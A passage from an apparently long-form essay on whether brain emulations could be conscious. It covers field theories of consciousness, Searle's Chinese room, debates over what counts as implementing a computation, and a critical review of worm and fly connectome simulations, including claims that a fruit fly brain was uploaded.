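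This comparison is weaker than it looks. At any one point and instant, the field consists of only six numbers, three electric and three magnetic. Each is a sum of many contributions, which can't be recovered separately from so few numbers. The pattern across the whole brain contains far more information, but that information is spread out in space, as the activity of neurons is.

McFadden's claim that neurons respond to the fields around them has stronger support. He cites experiments in which artificial fields about as strong as the brain's own changed the firing of neurons in whole animals, slices of brain tissue and cell cultures. A change of less than 1 mV across a neuron's membrane can be enough to alter its firing. In the fly model, an increase of 0.5 mV would have no noticeable effect on a neuron resting at −52 mV, but it would make one at −45.3 mV cross the threshold and spike. McFadden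 estimates that a single neuron's field reaches at most about 200 others, so a wider effect requires many neurons to fire in synchrony.

McFadden therefore predicts that consciousness accompanies synchronised firing, and some evidence supports this. In one study of monkeys, firing rates in two early visual areas did not track whether the animal saw a target, but slow rhythms in the local electric field did. However, neurons that fire together also have a stronger combined effect on the neurons they connect to, so the synapses could be responsible and the field a by-product. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change the field without changing when the neurons fire. That would be very hard if he is right that the field helps control their timing.

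Another difficulty for the field theory is that patients can seem to have two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain, although both halves still sit in one electromagnetic field. McFadden replies that fields weaken quickly with distance, so a conscious pattern can cross the brain only if relays of synchronised neurons carry it. This explains the apparent split, but it means that nerve fibres do much of the work of unifying consciousness, which was the field's main advantage.

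### What an emulation would have to include

If fields affect firing, an emulation has to calculate their effects. In the fly model's update rule, this would mean adding a term *e* for the push that the surrounding field gives each neuron:

*v*(new) = *v* + (Δt / 20 ms) × (−52 mV − *v* + *g* + *e*)

The program would calculate *e* at every step from the currents in nearby neurons. It would need each neuron's position, shape and orientation, none of which the fly model represents. But all of this is computable. McFadden himself says that a conventional computer could calculate how a magnet arranges iron filings.

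McFadden thinks the result would still not be conscious, because *e* is a number and not a field. The computer's own fields have a different pattern, and engineers try to stop them from affecting the computation. In his view, a conscious machine would need parts that influence one another through real fields. His example of such influence is a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex developed by artificial selection. After 5,000 generations it could tell two musical tones apart, and removing certain components made it worse at this even though no wires linked them to its inputs or outputs. He attributes this to electromagnetic coupling. IIT requires only the right wiring for neuromorphic hardware to be conscious, but McFadden's theory also requires similar coupling.

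Susan Pockett also identifies consciousness with patterns in the brain's field, but according to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, she doesn't think consciousness affects behaviour. If she is right, an emulation could leave out *e* and still behave normally.

### What each claim predicts

| Claim | Behaviour of a finished digital emulation | Would it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
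| The brain has non-computable dynamics (Penrose) | Differs from a brain's, however detailed the program | No |
| Consciousness is a field that affects neurons (McFadden) | Matches a brain's if the program calculates the field's effects | No |
| Consciousness is a field that does not affect behaviour (Pockett) | Matches a brain's even if the program ignores the field | No |

The microtubule proposal belongs in the first row only if Penrose is right that collapse is non-computable. Someone who rejects that part could still believe that quantum states in microtubules are conscious. Their claim would be that a program leaves out the physics consciousness depends on, though a detailed enough program could reproduce the behaviour.

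Researchers can test the first row by observing an emulation's behaviour. If an emulation calculated its activity from the brain's parts and local rules, and then learned, reasoned and proved theorems as well as the original person, Penrose's claim about human understanding would be very hard to maintain. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the builders might have measured some synapses wrongly or left out an ordinary process such as hormonal change. It would support Penrose only if it persisted as they corrected such errors and added detail.

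No such test can decide whether experience lies in a field. Researchers could run an emulation with and without *e* and see which version behaves more like a person. If the version with *e* did, that would be evidence that fields influence what brains do. But McFadden would expect neither version to be conscious, while a functionalist could accept the same result and conclude that the more humanlike version was conscious.

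## Whether a simulation of a mind can be a mind

McFadden's objection that a calculated field is only a number is a case of an older, more general argument. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched and a simulated fire burns nothing down, and asked why anyone would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything.

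Even a perfect simulation of a storm, accurate to every droplet, would not make the computer wet. Searle adds that mental states are biological products, like milk, and nobody thinks a program could produce milk by simulating the chemistry of lactation. In his view, whatever a computer simulates, it follows a program to turn the right inputs into the right outputs. Anyone who thinks brains are an exception therefore has to explain why.

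### The Chinese room and the water pipes

Searle's best-known argument that brains are no exception is the Chinese room. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines being locked in a room with rules, written in English, for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back characters that, unknown to him, are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, but he hasn't understood a word. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

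This argument is about understanding rather than experience, but Searle thought the same was true of pain and love. If he is right, someone could follow a program that simulates pain without anything feeling pain.

One reply, from researchers at Berkeley and MIT, bears directly on emulation. They imagine a program that simulates every neuron firing at every synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. If the machine doesn't understand the story, they argue, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle finds this an odd reply from AI researchers, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. When characters arrive, a man looks up which valves to open and close, and after he has produced all the right "firings", the Chinese answers come out at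 the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system has copied the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states.

Some people answer that the man and the pipes understand Chinese together, even if neither does alone. Searle calls this absurd. He also argues that if the man memorised the whole system and carried out the firings in his imagination, the system would be entirely inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

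As with the China brain, intuitions about a system this large are weak evidence. If each of 86 billion neurons fired once a second and the man turned one valve a second, he would need about 2,700 years to reproduce one second of brain activity.

Searle's argument also has a logical gap, because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the original room contains two separate causal systems, the man's brain and the marks on the paper, so it could contain two minds. He compares it to one computer running two AI programs. A functionalist can say the same about the man who has memorised the rules. Searle objects that this reasoning would imply that far too many things have minds. A stomach also takes something in, processes it and produces an output, so one could describe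 it as running a program, but nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything.

### What a simulation can reproduce

Some things are still real when simulated. A program can model an old mechanical adding machine wheel by wheel. No brass turns inside the computer, but when the simulated wheels add 2 and 2, the answer is a real sum. Similarly, a program that simulates a chess player's reasoning makes real chess moves and can win.

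So the storm comparison can't show that simulations never have the properties of what they simulate, and it leaves open whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. Chalmers sorts the cases by whether a property is what he calls an organisational invariant, meaning that it survives any change that preserves the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. Flying isn't one, because a system could keep that pattern and never leave the ground, and neither is digestion, because it requires food to break down. Addition is one, since beads, brass wheels and transistors can all do it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers puts minds in the same group as addition.

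Searle could accept everything about the adding machine. He says that his own desk calculator can calculate but doesn't understand that "4" means four. A simulated calculation is still a calculation because calculating never involved understanding. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, also denies that a simulated mind is a mind. He argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it, because feeling depends on a dynamic process and not just a computational one.

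The examples can't settle which group consciousness belongs to. The main argument for grouping it with addition is Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time, which has the weaknesses that Block and Mogensen identify.

### When does an object carry out a computation?

Searle also argued that even a stomach can be described as running a program. If almost anything can be described this way, the claim that the right program is enough for a mind would imply that almost anything has a mind.

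In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for an extreme version of this. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every such automaton. Take one that simply alternates between two states, A and B. As Chalmers reconstructs the argument, it applies to a rock in this way:

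1. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Call the states it passes through in the first minute *s*₁, those in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇.
3. Let "state *a*" mean being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and let "state *b*" mean being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, exactly as the automaton requires.

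The same method would work for a much longer sequence of states, including one that a brain emulation goes through.

Chalmers replies that implementation depends on what a system would do as well as on what it does. If the automaton's rule is that A leads to B, then being in state *a* must reliably cause the rock to enter state *b*. But a warm draught at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state that isn't on Putnam's list. An automaton can also have rules that it doesn't use on a particular run, such as a rule that C leads to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to C. Putnam has therefore matched the rock to one run of the automaton, known as a trace, rather than to the automaton itself.

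These conditions are easy to meet for automata without inputs. Chalmers shows that any object containing a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) implements every such automaton. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs and outputs doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, one device might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device also has a dial and records its inputs, it counts as implementing the second, although it never checks whether a number is prime.

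Chalmers's solution is to describe minds with automata whose states have many components, each with its own rule. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and these regions must affect one another as the rules require, whatever combination of values they start with. A rock has no such regions. An object could mimic this structure only if every component contained a record of all the others. With three components, the length of the records would triple at each step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long.

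Chalmers admits that his definition doesn't, in principle, exclude those enormous fakes, and that it may exclude some ordinary computers. Many computers use virtual memory, so a stored value can move between physical locations while the system tracks it. An emulated neuron's voltage might therefore have no fixed region of its own. Chalmers suggests that such a computer directly implements a more complicated automaton that is mathematically related to the simpler one, but he leaves the details to later work.

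The definition does rule out a similar claim from Searle in 1990, that his wall is running the word processor WordStar under some interpretation, because the wall's parts don't affect one another in the way the program requires. But Chalmers accepts that one system can carry out several computations at once. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once, so it might have several minds if computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers has already accepted this for a computer that runs two programs, but it is harder to accept for a human brain.

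### Idle machinery

On Chalmers's account, whether a system is carrying out a computation depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. It would be odd if someone's present experience depended on this. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) returns to Putnam's argument and defends the weaker conclusion that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program. If only what actually happens can affect experience, this weaker conclusion is enough for a computational theory of consciousness to imply, once again, that a rock is conscious.

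The best-known version of this worry is in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Maudlin supposes that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for some experience. He then designs a machine called Olympia out of water tanks, pipes and a hose. The tanks are lined up in the order the program would use them for that input. The hose moves along the row, filling some tanks and emptying others by knocking out their stoppers. Olympia goes through the right series of states, but it would do the same whatever the input was, so it isn't running the program.

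Maudlin then adds spare machines that can run the program properly. One of them would take over if the input were different, but it isn't, so the spares never move. Olympia and the spares together would respond correctly to every possible input, so the whole system implements the program. If someone jams the spares, it no longer does. Yet the spares were standing still anyway, so jamming them changes nothing that happens, and it seems incredible that doing so could switch an experience on or off.

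As Hardcastle explains in *Conscious Computations* (1993), Maudlin thinks that a computational theory of consciousness can't satisfy three conditions at once: that running the right program is enough for experience, that experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time, and that the computation is more than trivial.

Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), replies that in a real computation the input actively causes what the machine does. Olympia's input doesn't, so Olympia computes nothing. Klein (2008) bases computation on the dispositions of the working parts. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile because of how it is made, and a working part can likewise be disposed to respond to other inputs without any spare machinery nearby. On this account, a system can run a program for some inputs and not others. Both replies avoid making experience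 depend on the jammed spares, but they require rejecting the idea that only present activity counts, at least if "activity" excludes the active parts' dispositions.

### States that belong to the system

Kanai and Ma try to address the storm, rock and Olympia examples in a single account. They distinguish four relations that people often confuse when they talk about simulation.

| Relation | What it requires | Example |
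|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's | A climate model whose numbers stand for air pressure |
| Implementation | Physical states follow one another as the computation's states do, for all relevant inputs and disturbances | A device that follows the computation under an observer's ingenious code |
| Intrinsic realisation | As above, and the states are real causal distinctions within the system | A machine with a separate register for each variable |
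| Duplication | The same organisation and the same relevant physical make-up | A second brain made of living cells |

They argue that if consciousness is computational, it needs intrinsic realisation. Simulation is too weak because it depends on an observer, and duplication is more than is necessary.

The important step is from implementation to intrinsic realisation, which requires that any grouping of a system's physical states be the system's own. Physical causes must link one group to the next, and disturbing the system must change the groups in a lawful way. The present group and the input must together determine the next group, and renaming the groups must make no difference. Putnam's states *a* and *b* fail because they only list what the rock happened to do. Ma and Kanai write in their companion paper that a single trajectory fits many computations, but a real mechanism has an organised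 space of possible trajectories.

### A worked example

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a tiny system that has two variables, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input *u*, and its output is *x*. It updates like this:

*x*(next) = *y*

*y*(next) = *x* XOR *u*

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both variables start at 0 and that the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. At step 1, *x* takes the old value of *y*, which is 0, and *y* becomes 0 XOR 1, which is 1. The run continues as follows:

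| Step | Input *u* | *x* (the output) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 1 |

Three machines could produce this output. A recurrent machine has one physical register for *x* and one for *y*, and it overwrites both at every step. An unfolded circuit, like the feed-forward copy in the unfolding argument, has separate parts for *x*₀ and *y*₀, for *x*₁ and *y*₁, and so on. The third machine is a lookup table of outputs. Nobody could tell the three apart by trying different inputs, provided the run has no more steps than the circuit has parts for.

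They differ when an experimenter interferes with *y*. Suppose the experimenter holds *y* at 0 from step 1 onwards and doesn't change the inputs.

| Machine | What the experimenter does | Outputs, steps 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Nothing | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Recurrent machine | Holds the *y* register at 0 from step 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Unfolded circuit | Forces only *y*₁ to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
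| Unfolded circuit | Forces *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and *y*₄ to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Lookup table | Finds no part that acts as *y* | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |

In the recurrent machine, the same part is *y* at every step, so the experimenter needs only one clamp. In the unfolded circuit, the experimenter has to find and clamp a separate part for each step. The lookup table has no part to clamp. The experimenter could rewrite its entries to give the same outputs, but would have to work out the clamp's effects themselves. By Kanai and Ma's standard, only the recurrent machine has the same internal organisation as the original system.

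Kanai and Ma use this result to answer the unfolding argument. Their reply is sound about organisation, but the example doesn't show that having one lasting part for *y*, instead of several temporary ones, makes any difference to experience. They leave that question open, and the two machines' reports couldn't settle it.

The example also provides their answer to Maudlin. The recurrent machine doesn't need spare parts to respond correctly to other inputs, because the register that would respond is the same one that it reads and rewrites on the actual run. Olympia's spare parts do nothing on the actual run, so they aren't part of its organisation. This argument works well for the two-register machine but is harder to apply to brains. A neuron that stays silent throughout an experience is idle in one sense, but its neighbours would have behaved differently if it had fired. Kanai and Ma need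 a test that counts the silent neuron as part of the brain's organisation but excludes Olympia's jammed spare parts, and the toy example is too simple to provide one.

An emulation on an ordinary computer resembles the recurrent machine in some ways. Setting neuron B's stored voltage in the fly network to −44 mV, above its threshold, makes the program record a spike and pass it on to B's targets. Holding it at −52 mV keeps B silent. But all these effects go through the processor. Disturbing the processor could change thousands of emulated neurons at once, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent disturbance in a brain would be. Whether the emulation meets Kanai and Ma's standard therefore depends on which interventions count.

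### The theorem and the problem of scale

Kanai and Ma state their conditional result as a theorem. If a machine *M* intrinsically realises the organisation of a brain *B*, then for any property *Q* that depends only on that organisation,

*Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*)

They say that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. Similarly, if a triangle's area depends only on the lengths of its sides, two triangles with the same side lengths must have the same area. All the difficulty is in justifying the assumption that consciousness depends only on organisation, which they don't try to prove, and in defining when two systems have the same organisation.

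No machine will match a brain exactly, so they add an approximate version. If small changes in organisation make only small changes to experience, a machine that comes close to a brain's organisation will come close to its experience:

difference in experience ≤ *L* × difference in organisation

Here *L* is a fixed number that measures how sensitive experience is to changes in organisation. Nobody knows its value or has an agreed way to measure either difference, so engineers can't yet use the formula to calculate how accurate an emulation must be. Kanai and Ma have also worked out their definitions only for systems that change in discrete steps, have a finite number of states and involve no chance.

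The biggest gap, which Kanai and Ma acknowledge, is that a system can have genuine organisation at several scales. A brain and a computer running its emulation might match at the scale of neurons and differ completely at every finer scale. Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing between scales. They don't assume IIT's exclusion postulate, and allow that a system might be conscious at more than one scale at once. If so, an emulation could have experiences at the scale of its simulated neurons whatever its transistors were doing.

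They argue that leaving the scale open doesn't weaken the theorem, which applies to whichever scale turns out to be right. This is true, but it means the theorem can't be used to determine whether any actual emulation is conscious. A good spiking network might qualify if the relevant organisation is at the level of spikes, but if it is at the level of metabolism or individual molecules, the same network would fail whatever computer it ran on.

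### What the storm comparison proves

The storm comparison shows that simulating something doesn't automatically produce it. Kanai and Ma agree, noting that a film of a brain isn't conscious, and neither is a file containing a connectome, because nothing in the file acts on anything else.

The fact that a simulated storm is dry doesn't prove that an emulated brain would lack experience. We know the storm is dry because we know what wetness is and can check the computer for water. We have no similar check for experience, so the comparison works only if one assumes that experience is like wetness. The opposite comparison, that simulated addition is real addition, has the same weakness. It shows that a simulation can have some of its target's properties, but gives no reason to think that experience is one of them.

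Kanai and Ma also suggest that simulated water can be wet in its own domain, since it can make a virtual body float or cool down. This comparison helps less than it may seem to, because a virtual body can be wet while everything in the real world stays dry, whereas if a virtual person really feels pain, there is one more pain in the real world. The two sides disagree about whether the virtual person does feel it.

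The storm comparison is an argument against conscious emulations only if someone can explain what an emulation lacks and why experience needs it. Life, physical feedback and electromagnetic fields are all candidates, but the evidence for any of them would have to come from the theories that propose them, because the comparison provides none.

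## What simulations of worm, fly and mouse brains have shown

Most arguments about conscious emulations assume an emulation that does everything a brain does. Nobody has built one, even of a worm. The usual method is to map an animal's wiring, give every neuron a simple rule and see whether lifelike activity follows. This has worked much better for some circuits than for others, and the most lifelike results depend heavily on parts the builders added themselves.

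### The worm's missing signals

John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and projects such as OpenWorm have tried to simulate them, but according to the McGovern Institute, scientists have not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity in a computer. Deng, a researcher quoted by the institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn calls the worm the best argument against uploading people, since we ought to know exactly how the worm works if structure were enough to reproduce behaviour. The failure supports Deng's conclusion better than Cogburn's, because researchers can measure some of what the diagram omits.

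In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how activating a single neuron in the worm's head affects the others there. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a focused laser and glow more brightly when calcium rises inside them, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for up to half a second and filmed the others. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately.

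Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) had a reliable effect. As expected from the wiring diagram, pairs joined by a synapse were more likely to have one than pairs several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no effect.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so counting the synapses between two neurons isn't a fair prediction of how one affects the other. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made common assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each model neuron and compared the results with the worms. They scored the agreement with *R*², which compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average response every time:

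*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect model has an *R*² of 1. Suppose a model predicts responses of 0, 0 and 3 for three pairs of neurons, and the real responses are 2, 3 and 1. Even after the predictions are rescaled to fit as well as possible, to 0, 0 and 1, the squared errors add up to 4 + 9 + 0 = 13. Guessing the average, 2, for every pair gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so *R*² is 1 − 13/2 = −5.5. The worm model's *R*² was also below zero. It tended to pick out the pairs with stronger responses, but it predicted the size of the responses worse than a constant guess would have.

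One possible reason is that the model's connections had the wrong strengths and signs. The sensory neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it. When the team let a computer choose the best strengths and signs for the existing connections, agreement improved but remained poor.

Another possible reason is that the worm's neurons also communicate outside their synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor. No connectome shows these links. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that could not release these molecules normally. These worms had proportionally fewer working connections, and their signals matched the anatomy better, though still poorly.

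The clearest example is a neuron called RID, whose outgoing synapses are few and weak. Stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no synapses with. The shortest routes to them through the wiring take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. A search of the whole data set found 53 pairs of neurons that were reliably connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as signals between other pairs, so the peptides did not just slowly adjust the worm's general state.

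The experiment has limits. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 mm per second instead of the normal 0.15, and the team held them almost still during recording. The network model might have failed because of its assumptions about timing, although the silent synapses and RID's effects show a mismatch that doesn't depend on the model. Peptides may also carry fast signals less effectively in a larger brain, where they have further to drift.

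The measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical model did. So recording how neurons affect one another can supply some of what a connectome lacks, but the method would be hard to extend to larger brains. At one stimulus every 30 seconds, stimulating each neuron once would take about seven weeks for a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons and about 80,000 years for a human's 86 billion.

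*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and compares the effects of stimulating each one in simulation with Randi's map. Left undisturbed, the model settles into a state in which the forward neurons are more active than the reversal neurons, so it favours forward movement.

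### Testing the fly model's predictions

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but simulations based on its wiring have so far worked better. Shiu and colleagues included 127,400 neurons in their model and took almost everything in it from the connectome or earlier experiments. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 mV that each synapse contributes. They compare this with a network that had 734 adjustable numbers and was trained to perform a task.

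They first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In the model, driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire every time. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 simulation out of 100. In the original model, sugar on one side of the body also activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

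The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the team bred flies in which light switched on those neurons, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The table shows the results alongside those of some smaller tests.

| What the model predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Screen: activating this cell type lifts the proboscis | 10 of 11 |
| Screen: activating this cell type does not lift it | 91 of 95 |
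| This cell type, known to respond to sugar, does so | 10 of 10 |
| This sugar-responsive cell type can activate MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing this cell type weakens the response to sugar by more than a fifth | 3 of 5 |
| Silencing this cell type weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing this cell type leaves the response to water unchanged | 4 of 5 |

Reports about the model give its accuracy as either 91% or 95%. Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, claimed a "behavioural accuracy" of 91%, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The company's announcement, part of which General_Effort reposted in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, said that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with their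 experiments. The 95% figure matches the results of the screen, where 101 of 106 predictions were right. Of the remaining predictions, 84% were right.

The screen is also easier than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 cell types lifted the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%. The fly model scored higher and found 10 of the 14. But each prediction was a yes-or-no answer about one kind of neuron, so none of these percentages measures how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

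Stronger evidence comes from predictions about things nobody had tested. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, could not stop a fly from responding to a very strong sugar solution. The team activated the neurons in live flies and confirmed both predictions.

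The model also made a correct prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. Tracing signals through the whole network revealed this inhibition, whereas from the direct synapse counts alone, one might expect both groups to activate the grooming neuron.

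Some of the failures followed from what the model leaves out. The model wrongly predicted that activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom would have no effect on the proboscis. In a real fly, Phantom may silence a second inhibitory neuron and so release a third neuron from its control. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to release. The model also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model probably missed Usnea's role because it leaves out neuropeptide signalling, which also caused errors in the worm model.

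The worm and fly studies used different tests, so the fly's better results don't show that copying wiring works for flies and fails for worms. Randi's team scored the size of responses across most of the worm's head, while most of the fly tests asked whether a signal would reach a particular neuron in two well-studied circuits. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons and left the rest silent, whereas a living brain is continuously active. The model is good at tracing where some signals go but does not reproduce the activity of the whole brain.

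### The uploaded fly

On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." In a video, a virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and began to eat. Futurism reported that Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, presented it as a step in whole brain emulation, which he described as copying a biological brain "neuron by neuron". Two days later, Eon Systems published its own account, which more modestly described the fly as the integration of existing brain and body models.

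The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, and the body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passed sensory events to the brain model, calculated the brain's response, and turned the activity of a few neurons into commands for the body.

| Behaviour | What activates the brain model | Output that the program uses |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards | Taste neurons on the legs and proboscis | A neuron type called oDN1, which sets the speed |
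| Turning | The same taste neurons | Two neuron types, DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Grooming | "Virtual dust" that stimulates touch neurons in the antennae | Neurons that carry grooming signals down from the brain |
| Feeding | Contact with sugar | MN9 and other motor neurons of the proboscis |
| Escaping | Neurons that detect approaching objects | None, because the team had not connected escape to the body |

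Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate walking flies, worked out how to move the legs; the brain model did not. The team compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but it also means that a smooth gait is no evidence about the brain model, because the controllers produce the gait.

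A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord and work together in groups, but the virtual fly relies on only a handful. The team also had to decide how strongly each sensory event should excite the brain and how sharply the body should turn for a given firing rate. It says it chose these links by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". The virtual fly also has a model of the visual system, but the team calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does.

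Lappalainen and colleagues built that visual model using a different approach from Shiu's. They started with the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and trained the network on a visual task to fill in the unknown values. The trained network predicted neural activity across the fly's motion-detecting system. This suggests that researchers can predict more from a connectome if they also know something about what the circuit is for, although nobody knows how to specify the task that a whole brain performs.

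Eon's team says its results don't prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who now works for the company, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that no fly neuroscientist would have objected if the company had announced the first closed loop between a connectome-based brain model and a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which was already public, but not the new code that connects the model to the body.

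Calling a simulated fly an "upload" requires evidence about what happens inside the model. Carboncopies argues that validation would have to check whether the simulated neurons reproduce known patterns of activity in small circuits, not just whether the fly behaves recognisably. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking at the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves round as the fly turns. This test is realistic, because Shiu and colleagues say that a similar model of spiking neurons has reproduced the bump. Eon's account doesn't report such a test.

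### A worm brain in a fly body

The Transmitter reported that Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington had begun building a deliberately absurd simulation in December 2025 and posted a preprint about it in response to Eon's announcement. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which eLife published with reviews in August, describes how the team connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. The fly's 148 sensors measured the positions and movements of its body and legs. The team mixed these signals randomly and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without distinguishing touch neurons from smell neurons. A separate artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the fly's 42 leg actuators.

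The team trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many small changes and keeps those that raise a score. Here the score measured how well the fly's leg movements matched those of real flies. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can match behaviour closely without any biological accuracy, and that we learn nothing about either animal from their own model.

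They also say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's brain, since all the learning took place in the part they added. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One reviewer asked for this control, along with a version using shuffled worm wiring. Two others pointed out that worms crawl by producing rhythms and that flies walk with the help of rhythm-generating circuits, so the worm's network may have contributed something useful. The eLife editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more extensive analyses and a fuller description of the methods.

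The sphinx casts more doubt on the significance of the walking than on Eon's fly as a whole. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation. These may be compatible, since the sphinx also learned to imitate. But in Eon's fly, the training shaped the controllers, and the team set the links between them and the brain by hand. Whether the fly eats or grooms at the right moment still depends partly on the connectome.

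Shuffling the wiring is a simple way to test how much it contributes. When Minnick and colleagues did this, their virtual fly became much worse at finding odours, which shows that its steering depended on which neuron connects to which. Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that without details of the method it was unclear whether Eon's virtual fly was any more accurate than one with a random network.

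The same problem returned in September 2026, when people used a newly released connectome of a male fly to make virtual flies play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run Doom and control a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put such a flexible trained program on top of the connectome that he considered the connectome irrelevant.

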